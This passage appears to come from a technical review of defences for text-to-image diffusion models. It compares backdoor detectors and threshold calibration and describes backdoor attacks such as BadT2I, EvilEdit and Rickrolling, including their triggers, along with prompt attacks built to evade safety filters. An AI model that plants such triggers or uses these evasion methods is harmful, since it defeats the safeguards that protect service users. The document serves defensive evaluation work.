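TNC-Detect compares each step with a fixed average. A more flexible detector could predict what the next step should look like, given the current one. This is the idea behind Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train on harmless prompts only. (This is a different team from the one that built CSTI.)

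NDDL first compresses each step into a short list of numbers, in three groups:

- From the generator's first cross-attention layer, it measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention over the words, how complex the attention map is, how much attention each token gets, and how much the heads differ.
- From the latent, it measures the size of each channel, the change since the previous step, the change in that change (called curvature), and the energy in low, middle and high spatial frequencies.
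- From the predicted noise, it takes the same measures, with the variance of each channel in place of curvature.

A one-number latent that goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4 has zero curvature, while one that goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and back to 0.9 has a curvature of 0.5. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with eight attention heads and 77 token positions, the list has 142 numbers per step, far fewer than the 16,384 that IGD classifies.

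A small network then receives the list $r_t$ and the step number, and learns to predict how the list will change by the next step. Here the subscript counts forward through the run. The prediction error is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list and $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the predicted next one. NDDL averages the error over short windows of five steps and takes the largest window average as the score of the request. Short windows matter because a backdoor may disturb only part of a run. If the error is 10 at one step and 1 at the other 49, the average over the whole run is 1.18, which looks ordinary, but the average over the worst window is 2.8.

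Li and colleagues support the method with a short proof. If a backdoor shifts a step by $\delta_t$ and the network's error on normal steps is never more than $\eta_t$, then the error on the triggered step is at least $\lVert\delta_t\rVert - \eta_t$. When the shift is more than twice $\eta_t$, the error on the triggered step is therefore always larger than on a normal one. But the proof assumes that the network is equally accurate on the triggered run's own states, which were not in its training data. It also doesn't guarantee detection of a backdoor that makes many small shifts.

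### A threshold for the largest of several windows

The alarm threshold is the mean score of harmless validation prompts plus $m$ standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, $m = 3$ would flag 0.135% of harmless requests, or about one in 740.

The scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, because each one is the largest of several averages. If the averages of three windows, as in a check of steps 16 to 30, were independent and normal, the largest would be slightly skewed, and the same rule would flag 0.3% of harmless requests. Averages of squared errors usually have a longer upper tail than that. If the averages followed an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the rule would flag 1.4%, ten times the intended rate. A provider should therefore measure the rate by counting how many new harmless requests exceed the threshold, rather than calculate it from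 $m$.

Li and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, the value of $m$ they used, or how much time the detector adds. Their accuracy figures do give an upper bound on the false alarm rate. Each test used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts, so 99% accuracy means 20 mistakes. If all 20 were false alarms, the rate would be 2%. On the attack where the detector was least accurate (96.8%), the rate could be as high as 6.4%.

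The added time is probably modest, since the prediction network has between four and five million weights, far fewer than the generator. The map-complexity measure may well take longer because it needs a matrix decomposition for every attention head at every step.

### Why the published results disagree

The same few backdoors appear in most of these papers. BadT2I poisons the training data to plant a trigger, such as an invisible character or the sentence "I like this photo". EvilEdit changes the cross-attention weights directly, so that a phrase like "beautiful cat" produces some other object. Rickrolling alters the text encoder and uses a Cyrillic letter that looks like an ordinary "o" as its trigger. VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the denoising network.

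The table compares NDDL's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those of TNC-Detect and a third detector, SET, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell lists the accuracy of the paper's own detector, followed by that of NaviT2I, an older detector that all three papers used for comparison. Guessing would score 50%.

| Backdoor | NDDL's test | TNC-Detect's test | SET's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.0% / 96.3% | 93.8% / 91.4% | 99.3% / 93.1% |
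| EvilEdit | 98.5% / 94.8% | 74.4% / 63.4% | 65.1% / 61.2% |
| Rickrolling | 98.2% / 88.0% | not tested | 97.9% / 88.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | not tested | 96.2% / 93.9% | 96.9% / 93.2% |

The TNC-Detect figures for BadT2I are for the single-character trigger. NDDL looks far better on EvilEdit, but NaviT2I also scores over 30 points higher in NDDL's test than in the other two. NDDL's test was easier in some way, so the 98.5% can't be compared with the 74.4%.

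One possible reason is the choice of prompts. In SET's test of EvilEdit, every triggered prompt was about a cat, while the harmless ones were random COCO captions. A detector that reacted to cats would have scored well without detecting any backdoor. NDDL's test drew its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and the paper doesn't state whether the harmless ones were about the same subjects. A trigger can also make the prompt longer, and NDDL's attention measures include one number for every token position. Running the triggered prompts through a clean copy of the generator would be an easy check, because any alarms there would be reactions to the wording.

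NDDL's AUROC figures don't help settle this. In all 25 results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering five detectors and five backdoors, AUROC is within 1.1 points of accuracy. In the other two papers, the two often differ by 10 points or more. AUROC is almost equal to accuracy when it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. NDDL's figures may have been calculated this way, in which case they add no information.

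The papers' results also differ on when in a run a backdoor is easiest to detect. In a test that used BadT2I, NDDL did best on steps 16 to 30 of 50 and worst on steps 1 to 15. Wang and colleagues found BadT2I's disturbance mainly in the first fifth of the run, while the disturbance from EvilEdit and from a backdoor planted by personalising the model on a few pictures spread over the first three fifths. The difference presumably comes from what each detector measures, but neither paper explains it. If NDDL can't flag a run until step 30, a provider that stops the run then saves only two fifths of the steps.

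NDDL's component tests are also a little surprising. On BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with attention alone, 59.5% with the latent alone and 58.7% with the predicted noise alone. Combining all three raised it to 99%. Signals can complement each other like this, but TNC-Detect got 93.8% on the same kind of attack using only predicted noise. NDDL's summary of the noise may discard information that TNC-Detect uses. The experiment is worth repeating before building all three groups of measurements.

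Results are weaker on newer generators. NDDL's accuracy was 91% to 92% on two diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, each tested with only one backdoor. For Stable Diffusion 3, Wang and colleagues had to replace the change in predicted noise with the change in the latent. Accuracy on BadT2I was then 77% for the single-character trigger and 85% for the sentence trigger. None of the three papers tests a video generator.

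When NDDL flags a request, it can also look for the words responsible. It replaces each word in turn with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks how far the score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it recovered the whole trigger for 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a full-sentence trigger. Trying five replacements for each word in a 20-word prompt takes 100 extra runs, so this method is suited to investigating an alarm afterwards.

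### Disturbing the run on purpose

Some backdoors leave little trace in an undisturbed run. IBA, for example, uses the grammatical structure of an ordinary sentence as its trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) designed SET for such cases in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. Unlike NDDL, which only observes, SET multiplies the generator's attention scores by 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and measures how far the attention layers' output moves each time.

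Suppose a location's attention scores for three words are 2, 0 and 0, and the words' values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The normal output is 0.74. Multiplying the scores by 0.2 spreads the attention more evenly and lowers the output to 0.47, while multiplying them by 7 puts nearly all of it on the first word and raises the output to 0.90. SET uses the pattern of these shifts, over several layers and the first five steps, as its description of the request. A small network trained on 1,000 harmless prompts maps their descriptions into a compact ball, and SET flags any request that falls outside it. Five multipliers at five steps could require up to 25 extra runs of the diffusion model, which is a lot compared with the 50 steps that generate the image.

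On the IBA attack, SET had an accuracy of 64.9%, while six other detectors had accuracies between 40% and 52%. SET's AUROC was much higher than its accuracy, at 92.9%, so its scores separate backdoored samples from benign ones well, but the boundary of the ball is in the wrong place for this attack. A provider without backdoor examples has no obvious way to know where to move the boundary.

The more serious problem is that SET's performance depends heavily on its settings. Its average AUROC over five backdoors is 95.1% with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 61.8% with 800, 44.5% with 1,200 and 70.1% with 1,500. There is no sensible reason for 1,000 to work so much better. The number of steps matters as much, with 42.0% for the setting labelled 3 and 68.3% for the one labelled 7. SET never trains on a backdoor, but finding out that 1,000 prompts and five steps are the right choice requires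 labelled backdoor prompts. A provider facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have them, and should expect results closer to those from the other settings.

An AUROC below 50% also means that triggered requests tended to land nearer the centre of the ball than harmless ones, and therefore looked more normal. Some backdoors produce nearly the same picture every time, so their runs may vary less than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues prove that triggered and harmless requests can respond differently to scaling, but their theorem doesn't establish which responds more. A detector that only flags large deviations will miss a manipulation that makes runs unusually regular.

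### Sudden changes and badly drawn pictures

Diffusion models also behave abnormally when nobody has attacked them, for example when they draw a hand with too many fingers. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) links such faults to abrupt changes in the deepest layers of the network during the first 40% of the run. Its tool, DUNE, keeps a running average of each internal value, weighting the old average at 70% and the new value at 30%. It takes the logarithm of each new value divided by the previous average, so a new value of 2.0 and an average of 1.0 give 0.69. DUNE marks the values with the largest results and damps them.

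A provider could record the same ratios, but DUNE can't flag whole requests as it stands. It marks a fixed share of the values in every picture, so a flawless picture gets as many marks as a badly drawn one. To flag requests, the provider would need to compare the size of the changes with those in ordinary runs, and nobody has tested whether that separates manipulated runs from others. If the link with faults is real, this comparison would also flag many harmless requests that the generator draws badly.

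### Asking the model how probable a latent is

A diffusion model learns about the distribution of its training data, so it could be used to judge whether a latent is improbable. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. One adds noise to a sample, removes it and measures how much the sample has changed. Another estimates the probability density and flags samples where it is low. The third flags samples where the score, the gradient of the log density, is large.

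Getting the score takes almost no extra computation, since it is the network's predicted noise divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. But according to the survey, calculating the density from the score takes heavy computation and is prone to error when there are many dimensions. The survey also notes that a large score means the density changes steeply at that point, not necessarily that it is low.

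Even exact log densities and scores can mislead, as the starting noise shows. The log density of a standard normal distribution is a constant minus half the squared length, so a latent of all zeros has the highest possible density. Its log density is 8,192 higher than a typical latent's, and its score is zero, while a typical latent's score has a length of 128. Both methods would therefore rate the all-zero latent as the most ordinary one possible, but random sampling will never produce it, and the squared-length test puts it 90 standard deviations below the mean. Ordinary samples in many dimensions lie in a thin shell some distance from the peak, so a detector has to look for values that are too high as well as too low.

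Backdoors pose a further difficulty because a tampered model has learned to make the attacker's picture when it receives the trigger. It therefore assigns that picture a high probability for that prompt, so its own density can't reveal the tampering.

The first method, removing noise and comparing, works best when the model was trained only on normal examples, such as intact factory parts. Such a model repairs a scratch because it never learned to draw one. A general image generator can already draw nudity and gore, so it would reproduce them about as faithfully as harmless images.

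### Abnormal requests and harmful ones

The same reasoning applies to every detector in this section. If someone rewords a request for a violent picture into innocent-sounding English, an unmodified model processes the prompt in the usual way, as it does the four horsewomen prompt. In the backdoor papers, "benign" means only that a prompt contains no trigger, so a benign prompt can still ask for gore.

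The evidence for NDDL suggests that it is blind to content. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 harmless prompts and found that the step-to-step changes followed much the same curve whatever the prompt described, so the detector can learn a single normal pattern. But if a portrait and a harbour at dusk follow the same curve, a nude probably does too. TNC-Detect seems similar, since it did about equally well whether its clean reference prompts came from a collection about faces or one about dogs. A detector that ignores subject matter is good for finding backdoors because it gives few false alarms on unfamiliar subjects, but ignoring subject matter also makes it a poor content filter.

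False alarms are just as plausible as missed detections. An artist might ask for a pure white canvas with one black line, or set the guidance scale to 20. Either could push the run outside the provider's baseline, as the watercolour add-on might. TNC-Detect provides some experimental support for the guidance example. How often such false alarms would happen is unknown, since none of the three papers tests unusual artistic requests. They don't test reworded harmful requests either.

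A provider could test whether the detector measures manipulation by running four sets of requests on its own service: everyday prompts, harmful requests in innocent wording, strange but harmless artistic requests, and prompts that trigger a backdoor it has planted in a test copy. It should set the threshold on separate everyday prompts, then measure the share of alarms in each set. If the detector does measure manipulation, only the backdoor set should raise many alarms. Prompts full of odd character strings, which some automated attacks produce, would make a useful fifth set. They might look abnormal even on a clean model, but a fluent rewording of the same request might not.

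The provider should also respond differently to the two kinds of alarm. A content detector's alarm is a reason to block the image. If an abnormality detector fires on a prompt like "beautiful cat", the user probably wanted a cat, so the provider should investigate the model or the add-on weights.

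## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Published results are a poor guide for setting a provider's alarm threshold. About half of a typical test set is harmful, but most users of an image service want nothing forbidden. A false alarm rate that looks tolerable in a paper can therefore mean that a service wrongly refuses a very large number of users.

### From a benchmark score to refused requests

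Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1% of them are harmful, though the real share would depend on the service and its rules. That makes 10,000 harmful requests and 990,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful requests raises 9,500 correct alarms, and the table shows how many false alarms it would also raise at different false alarm rates. The first two rates come from Yang and colleagues' tests of IGD, which classifies the predicted noise. The rate was 26.12% when the harmful test prompts were ordinary I2P prompts and 7.44% when they were mostly adversarial.

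| False alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.12% | about 259,000 | 9,500 | 4% |
| 7.44% | about 74,000 | 9,500 | 11% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,500 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the detector still catches 95% of harmful requests at such a strict threshold, which none of the detectors described so far has shown. If it caught only 50%, there would be 5,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so 83% of alarms would be correct. Even with 95% detection and a 0.1% false alarm rate, about half of the alarms would be false if only one request in a thousand were harmful.

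A provider that wants to catch 95% of both the adversarial prompts and the ordinary I2P prompts has to accept roughly the higher of IGD's two false-alarm rates. Both rates use COCO captions as the harmless prompts. They differ because Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each harmful set, and the adversarial prompts allowed a stricter one. At that stricter threshold, IGD would probably miss more than 5% of the ordinary I2P prompts, so the provider has to use the looser one.

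The figures are also less stable than their two decimal places suggest. The adversarial tests include 200 sexual prompts from I2P that appear to be unaltered. The false alarm rate was 6% for these and 26% for 100 other sexual prompts from I2P. With 100 prompts, the threshold depends on the five or so that score lowest, so a few unusual prompts can change it substantially. Overlap with the training data could also explain the difference. The paper states that the 200 prompts are distinct from the other test prompts, but not that they are distinct from the training prompts.

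The mix of requests also affects which threshold looks best. Liu and colleagues report that Wukong's F1 score peaks at thresholds of 0.5 to 0.6 and changes little between 0.4 and 0.7 on their dataset, where more than half of the images are unsafe. At 95% detection, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% lowers precision from 99% to 95% in a balanced test, but from 49% to 16% when 1% of traffic is harmful. A threshold chosen by F1 on a balanced test will usually be too low for a public service.

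### How many harmless requests a test needs

A provider that wants a false alarm rate below 0.1% has to test on enough harmless requests to detect a higher one. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the provider needs a test with no alarms in which

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For $p$ = 0.001, this gives $n$ = 2,995. IGD's main test had 647 harmless prompts. Even if IGD had raised no false alarms on them, the test would only have supported the claim that its false alarm rate was below 0.46%.

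A test that allows no false alarms in 3,000 requests can also reject a detector that meets the limit. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. With 20,000 requests, the provider could allow up to 12 false alarms and make the same claim, and that detector would pass about 79% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to setting a threshold. Li and colleagues, who built CSTI, score 200 harmless prompts that they didn't use for training and compare each new request with them:

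$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless scores at least as high as the new one}}{200 + 1}$$

CSTI raises an alarm when this value is 7.5% or less, which happens when no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts score as high. If new harmless requests come from the same source as the 200, the false alarm rate will average no more than 7.5%.

CSTI's three-step version stayed within this limit at 4.2%, but its single-step versions exceeded it at 10.4% to 15.9%. With 200 calibration prompts, chance can easily move the rate by two or three points, but it is unlikely to explain an increase of eight points. The calibration prompts probably differed from the test prompts in some way that affected the detector, so the rate can exceed the limit in practice.

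The main comparison between CSTI and its competitors uses a different threshold. Li and colleagues set it on the 300 harmless test prompts themselves, so that at most 15 (5%) would trigger an alarm. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but with so few prompts, a measured rate of 5% could correspond to a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%.

Two hundred calibration prompts are also too few for a strict threshold. The smallest value $p_{\text{safe}}$ can take is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a detector set to 0.1% would never raise an alarm. With 999 prompts it could, but only when a new request scored above all of them. The false alarm rate would average 0.1% across many such calibrations, but a provider calibrates only once and has a 37% chance of getting a higher rate. With 2,995 prompts, that chance falls to 5% if an alarm still requires a score above all of them.

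### Several checks on one request

If a detector checks each request at five steps and has a 1% false alarm rate at each, it can flag up to 5% of harmless requests. The total is 5% if every false alarm falls on a different request, 4.9% if the checks are independent, and 1% if all five checks flag the same requests. Latents at neighbouring steps are similar, so the total usually falls between 1% and 5%.

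Separate detectors for several kinds of harm add false alarms in the same way. Checking seven categories at five steps takes 35 comparisons per request. If each comparison has a 0.1% false alarm rate, together they could flag up to 3.5% of harmless requests, or about 35,000 in the example above.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of checks. For a total of 0.1% over five checks, each check gets 0.02%. The total can't exceed the limit, but if the checks often flag the same harmless requests, the total will be well below the limit and the detector will miss harmful requests it could have caught. Each threshold also needs more data, since setting one at 0.02% by rank requires at least 4,999 harmless requests.

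A user's chance of getting a false alarm also grows with each request. Someone who makes 100 harmless pictures in a month, at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per picture, has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. A service that suspends accounts after a single alarm would need a much lower rate than one that only withholds the picture.

### Treating the run as one test

A provider can also calibrate all the checks in a run together. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for memorisation, in which a model reproduces a picture from its training data. The study used a small model that generates 32 × 32 pixel pictures without a prompt. Its training set was CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, with 50 extra copies of each of 100 pictures to encourage memorisation.

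They tested two measurements, each of which gives one number per step. One is the trace of the network's Jacobian:

$$M_t = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial F(u_t)}{\partial u_t}\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the network's input and $F$ its output. The trace sums how much each output number changes when the matching input number changes slightly. It indicates how sharply the model's probability peaks around the current sample, and memorised pictures tend to produce sharp peaks. Jing and colleagues estimate the trace with ten random probes because calculating it exactly would be slow.

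The other measurement is the "spikiness" of the activations at one layer, which is the standard deviation, across channels, of each channel's highest value. Four channels with highest values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a spikiness of 0, while 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 1.7. Collecting this measurement for 25,000 runs took about two hours on one graphics card, compared with six for the trace.

A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, receives one of the measurements as the run proceeds. At every step, it estimates the probability $\hat q_t$ that the run will end in a memorised picture. It learns to do this from runs labelled by whether they ended in one.

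To set the threshold, Jing and colleagues take runs that did not end in memorised pictures and keep only the highest score from each:

$$Z_i = \max_t\, \hat q_t^{(i)}$$

The alarm threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the highest scores from each of $n$ runs, where $\alpha$ is the allowed false alarm rate. With 383 runs and a limit of 5%, this is the 365th smallest. A new run raises an alarm at the first step where its score exceeds the threshold. Because the threshold is based on the highest score in each run, checking at every step doesn't push the false alarm rate above the limit.

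A run that is not heading for memorisation is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. This holds for any scoring network, including a useless one that would catch very little memorisation. The guarantee requires that the scoring network be fixed before calibration and that the calibration runs and the new run be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The experiment meets both conditions because every run uses the same model and sampler with an independent random seed. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so, as with CSTI's rule, one particular threshold can have a somewhat higher false-alarm rate.

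The table compares this method with a Bonferroni correction over the sampler's 18 steps, both with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The last column gives the average noise level at the decision. The noise level starts at 80 and falls during the run, so a higher number means an earlier alarm.

| Measurement | Calibration | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Noise level at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
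| Jacobian trace | Bonferroni | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 |
| Jacobian trace | highest score in run | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.4 |
| Spikiness | Bonferroni | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.9 |
| Spikiness | highest score in run | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.7 |

Both methods catch nearly every memorised picture, so the gain is mainly in timing. The noise level at step 8 is 5.3, so a typical alarm comes a little under halfway through the run. Calibrating on the highest score moves the average decision earlier for spikiness, to a noise level between those of steps 7 and 8, but makes almost no difference for the trace.

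The two methods differ much more in how much calibration data they need. At a 5% limit, Bonferroni needs at least 359 runs and the other method at least 19. At a 0.1% limit, they need at least 17,999 and 999.

The detection rates are high partly because Jing and colleagues left out the difficult cases. They used a copy-detection network to compare each finished picture with the training set, and counted a similarity above 0.9 as memorised and one below 0.5 as new. Of 25,000 runs, 2,881 were memorised, 5,104 were new, and 17,015 (68%) fell in between. The tests exclude the in-between runs, and Jing and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover them. It is unknown how often these runs would raise an alarm. If half of them did, the detector would stop about a third of all runs because of these alarms alone.

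### Adapting the method to harmful content

The trace and the spikiness measure signs of memorisation, and there is no reason to expect them to rise when a model depicts a gun. A provider would need to replace them with scores that respond to content, such as those from CSTI or FlowGuard at several steps. It could score each harm category at each step, put the categories on a common scale, and calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each run. The guarantee would then cover all 35 comparisons in the earlier example with a single threshold.

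An image service would have to put the borderline cases back in, because it can't set aside two thirds of its requests for being hard to classify. Its policy must either allow or prohibit a bloodied film poster or a classical nude, and if it allows the picture, similar pictures belong in the calibration set. Including them will probably raise the threshold and lower the detection rate.

Exchangeability is harder to achieve with real users. Prompts change from week to week, and a new film can change what thousands of people ask for in a day. One person may also send 50 variations of the same request, which provide much less information than 50 independent requests. Using recent data helps with changing prompts, and sampling one request per user helps with repetition, but neither makes the guarantee exact. The method is still a good way to choose a threshold, but the provider should then measure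 the false alarm rate on later traffic.

The limit concerns only harmless requests. It provides no assurance about detection, which can fall whenever harmful requests start to look different.

### What a harmful label means

Setting a reliable threshold requires accurate labels. IGD's tests count every I2P prompt as harmful, but Schramowski and colleagues warn that the prompts are not guaranteed to produce inappropriate images. In Liu and colleagues' seed experiment, only 32.28% of the images were unsafe.

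Of 1,000 I2P requests with that share, 323 would produce unsafe pictures and 677 would produce safe ones. A detector that flags 950 of the requests scores 95% by IGD's labels, but it wrongly flags at least 627 of the 677 safe requests, or about 93%. A perfect detector of unsafe pictures would flag only the 323 and score 32% by the same labels. These numbers are only illustrative, because Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL and a language model's judgements, while IGD's main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

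A provider might want to block the other requests too, such as a prompt that plainly asks for a beheading but happens to produce a harmless picture with this particular seed. Li and colleagues aim to stop risky prompts whether or not the picture would turn out harmful. But the provider has to decide whether an alarm is about the request or the picture, and label its data accordingly. If it is about the picture, the prompts marked in the I2P collection as mostly producing inappropriate images make a cleaner harmful set.

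Labels based on the picture depend on the person or classifier assigning them. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four automatic safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them as unsafe, ShieldGemma 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.43% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. The 1% harmful share assumed in the first example could therefore change tenfold depending on the classifier.

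Labeling mistakes in the harmless test set matter most when the target false alarm rate is low. If 0.5% of the supposedly harmless requests are harmful and the detector catches 95% of those, the measured false alarm rate can't fall below about 0.48%, even if every alarm is correct. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), on a safety monitor for language models, calls its own false alarm rates "apparent" for this reason. People should therefore review every alarm in a harmless test set. This takes little work at a rate near 0.1%, since 3,000 requests would produce about three alarms.

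Using the detector to clean the test set causes the opposite error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how many of a system's refusals come from its guard, describes a study in which researchers kept only harmless images that the guard under test had already passed and rewrote any prompt that triggered a false alarm. They reported a false alarm rate of 0.0% to 0.4%, which is low because of how they chose the data.

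### Checking whether the detector has learned style

Because I2P prompts and COCO captions differ in style, a detector trained to separate them could do quite well by recognising digital paintings. IGD's result on the 4chan prompts reduces this concern, but the harmless prompts in that test are still captions, so the test doesn't measure how often IGD would stop a harmless digital painting.

To check whether the detector has learned the style of I2P prompts rather than unsafe content, a provider should run it on harmless prompts written in that style. Lexica, the source of I2P, has many, such as prompts about castles and cats. I2P also contains harder examples, because about 17% of its prompts, or roughly 800, produced no unsafe image in ten attempts by Liu and colleagues. If the detector flags 2% of captions but 30% of harmless Lexica prompts, it has probably learned style, and 30% is closer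 to the false alarm rate that artists on the service would experience.

Matched pairs are a more precise test. Each pair contains a harmful prompt and a harmless one that differs as little as possible, such as "an oil painting of a soldier lying dead in the snow" and the same soldier lying asleep in a bed. The provider should use the same seed for both, so that they start from identical noise, and count how often the harmful version scores higher. A detector that responds only to style will score it higher in about half the pairs. CoPro, the collection with harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, suits this test, but Liu and colleagues report only overall scores on it, not how often the harmful prompt in a pair scores higher.

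Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built a larger collection of 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, in nine categories such as violence, privacy and illegal activities. They also made harmful counterparts for a random 1,800 of these, of which 1,785 passed their checks, and tested both groups on five image services. False alarm rates can vary widely between categories, which an average would hide. FLUX1.1-Pro, an image model with an external filter, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about public information on organisations.

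A worse fault is that, on the paired prompts about illegal activities, two services refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and the web version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% and 67%. For example, some services refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic picture of smugglers planning such routes in a warehouse. These filters probably respond more to particular words than to the harm.

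Li and colleagues used 1,600 of the harmless OVERT prompts to test detectors that run during generation, after adapting the trainable ones on another 200. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI flagged 5.3% of the prompts, IGD 15.8% and Wukong 20.4%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they flagged 8.3%, 16.2% and 18.2%. The paper doesn't report how many harmful prompts the adapted detectors still caught, and a detector can always reduce false alarms by flagging fewer prompts, including harmful ones. Some of the alarms may have been justified, because harmless prompts can produce harmful pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which refused almost nothing in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, produced harmful pictures from 10.8% of the harmless prompts, according to a majority of three AI models. This happened most often in the copyright category.

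Difficult prompts like these help a provider find weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for language models that also handle images, reports both kinds of test. Different versions of the guard flagged roughly 6% to 15% of harmless queries written to look suspicious, 4% to 5% of ordinary text queries, and under 1% of ordinary queries with images. A provider also needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

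### A procedure for choosing the threshold

The provider should first decide how many harmless requests it can tolerate wrongly refusing. If it accepts 1,000 per million, its false alarm limit is 0.1% for the whole run, across all steps and harm categories combined. It should set this limit before looking at the detection rate, or it will be tempted to accept more false alarms to make the detector look better.

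Next, the service should draw a random sample of recent requests, with at most one per user, and run the detector on them while leaving all blocking to its other filters. The sample must include requests that the current detector would have stopped, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake in the study with the 0.0% to 0.4% rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%, the service needs about 3,000 harmless requests if none exceed the threshold, and more if a few are allowed to.

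Live traffic also contains harmful requests, which the provider has to remove before calibration. If 1% of requests are harmful and score highest, a threshold that flags the top 0.1% of all traffic will catch only a tenth of them. Instead of labeling the whole sample, reviewers can sort it by score and judge the finished pictures from the top down, with the scores hidden, until they reach the first harmless one. If the sample contains 3,000 harmless requests, that picture's score is the threshold. Reviewers would probably judge a few dozen pictures in a sample of this size, or more if the detector ranks poorly.

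The provider should then measure the false alarm rate separately for each language and for different kinds of harmless request, such as portraits, medical illustrations, news scenes and games. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is in Vietnamese and the detector flags 5% of it, but only 0.05% of everything else. The overall rate is just under 0.1%, so the service meets its limit while refusing one in twenty harmless requests in Vietnamese. I2P and COCO are largely English, so published results are little help in estimating rates for other languages. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests in each group, or 60,000 for 20 groups. If a language has fewer, the provider can still calculate an upper bound on its false alarm rate, which is about 1% for 300 requests with no alarms.

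The provider has to repeat all of this when the generator changes. Yang and colleagues tested IGD on three versions of Stable Diffusion, each time choosing the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts. For illegal activities, the false alarm rate was 58% on version 1.4, 26% on 1.5 and 35% on 2.1. For hate, it was 2%, 0% and 30%. Small test sets account for some of this variation, but the averages over all seven categories stayed between 18% and 20%, so a provider that checked only the average would have missed these changes. A new sampler, guidance scale or number of steps can also change the scores. If the provider keeps a fixed set of reviewed prompts and seeds, with users' permission, it can run the same requests through the old and new versions and see which ones now raise an alarm. It still needs to review the new version's pictures, because the same prompt and seed may produce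 a different picture.

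## Testing whether attackers can evade the check

A threshold calibrated on last month's traffic works only if next month's users behave similarly, but people who want forbidden pictures keep changing a refused request until something gets through. Several papers report good results when testing their detectors on prompts of this kind. However, those prompts come mostly from attacks on text filters, or on models whose developers have tried to remove nudity. Catching them shows that a detector's accuracy transfers to attacks on other defences. An adaptive attack, designed to evade the detector itself, is a harder test.

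### Attacks made for other defences

Yang and colleagues, who built IGD, took 200 sexual prompts from I2P and applied five published attacks to them. SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and DiffZOO look for prompts that get past safety filters. Ring-A-Bell revives concepts that developers have removed from a model, and P4D searches for gaps in a model's safeguards. The researchers had trained IGD only on unaltered prompts. Each test set had equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless COCO captions. The paper doesn't give the size of each set, so the table shows the sizes that fit its percentages.

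| Harmful prompts | Number | Accuracy | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 200 | 94.25% | 6.00% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 200 | 94.00% | 7.50% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 115 | 94.78% | 6.09% |
| SneakyPrompt | 200 | 93.25% | 7.50% |
| P4D | 200 | 93.00% | 7.50% |
| DiffZOO | 374 | 93.32% | 8.29% |

Over the six rows, accuracy averages 93.77% and the false alarm rate averages 7.15%. The attacks started from the unaltered prompts, so the first row is the natural comparison. Relative to that row, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points and raised the false alarm rate by at most 2.3 points, differences small enough to be due to chance.

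Still, the 200 original prompts may have been unusually easy for IGD. At its default cut-off, it missed 2.5% of them, compared with 12% of the 100 other sexual prompts from I2P. If the difference is because the 200 prompts overlap with the training prompts, the attacks reworded requests the classifier had already seen, and new requests would be harder to catch. Like IGD's other tests, this one counts every prompt as harmful, whatever the picture shows.

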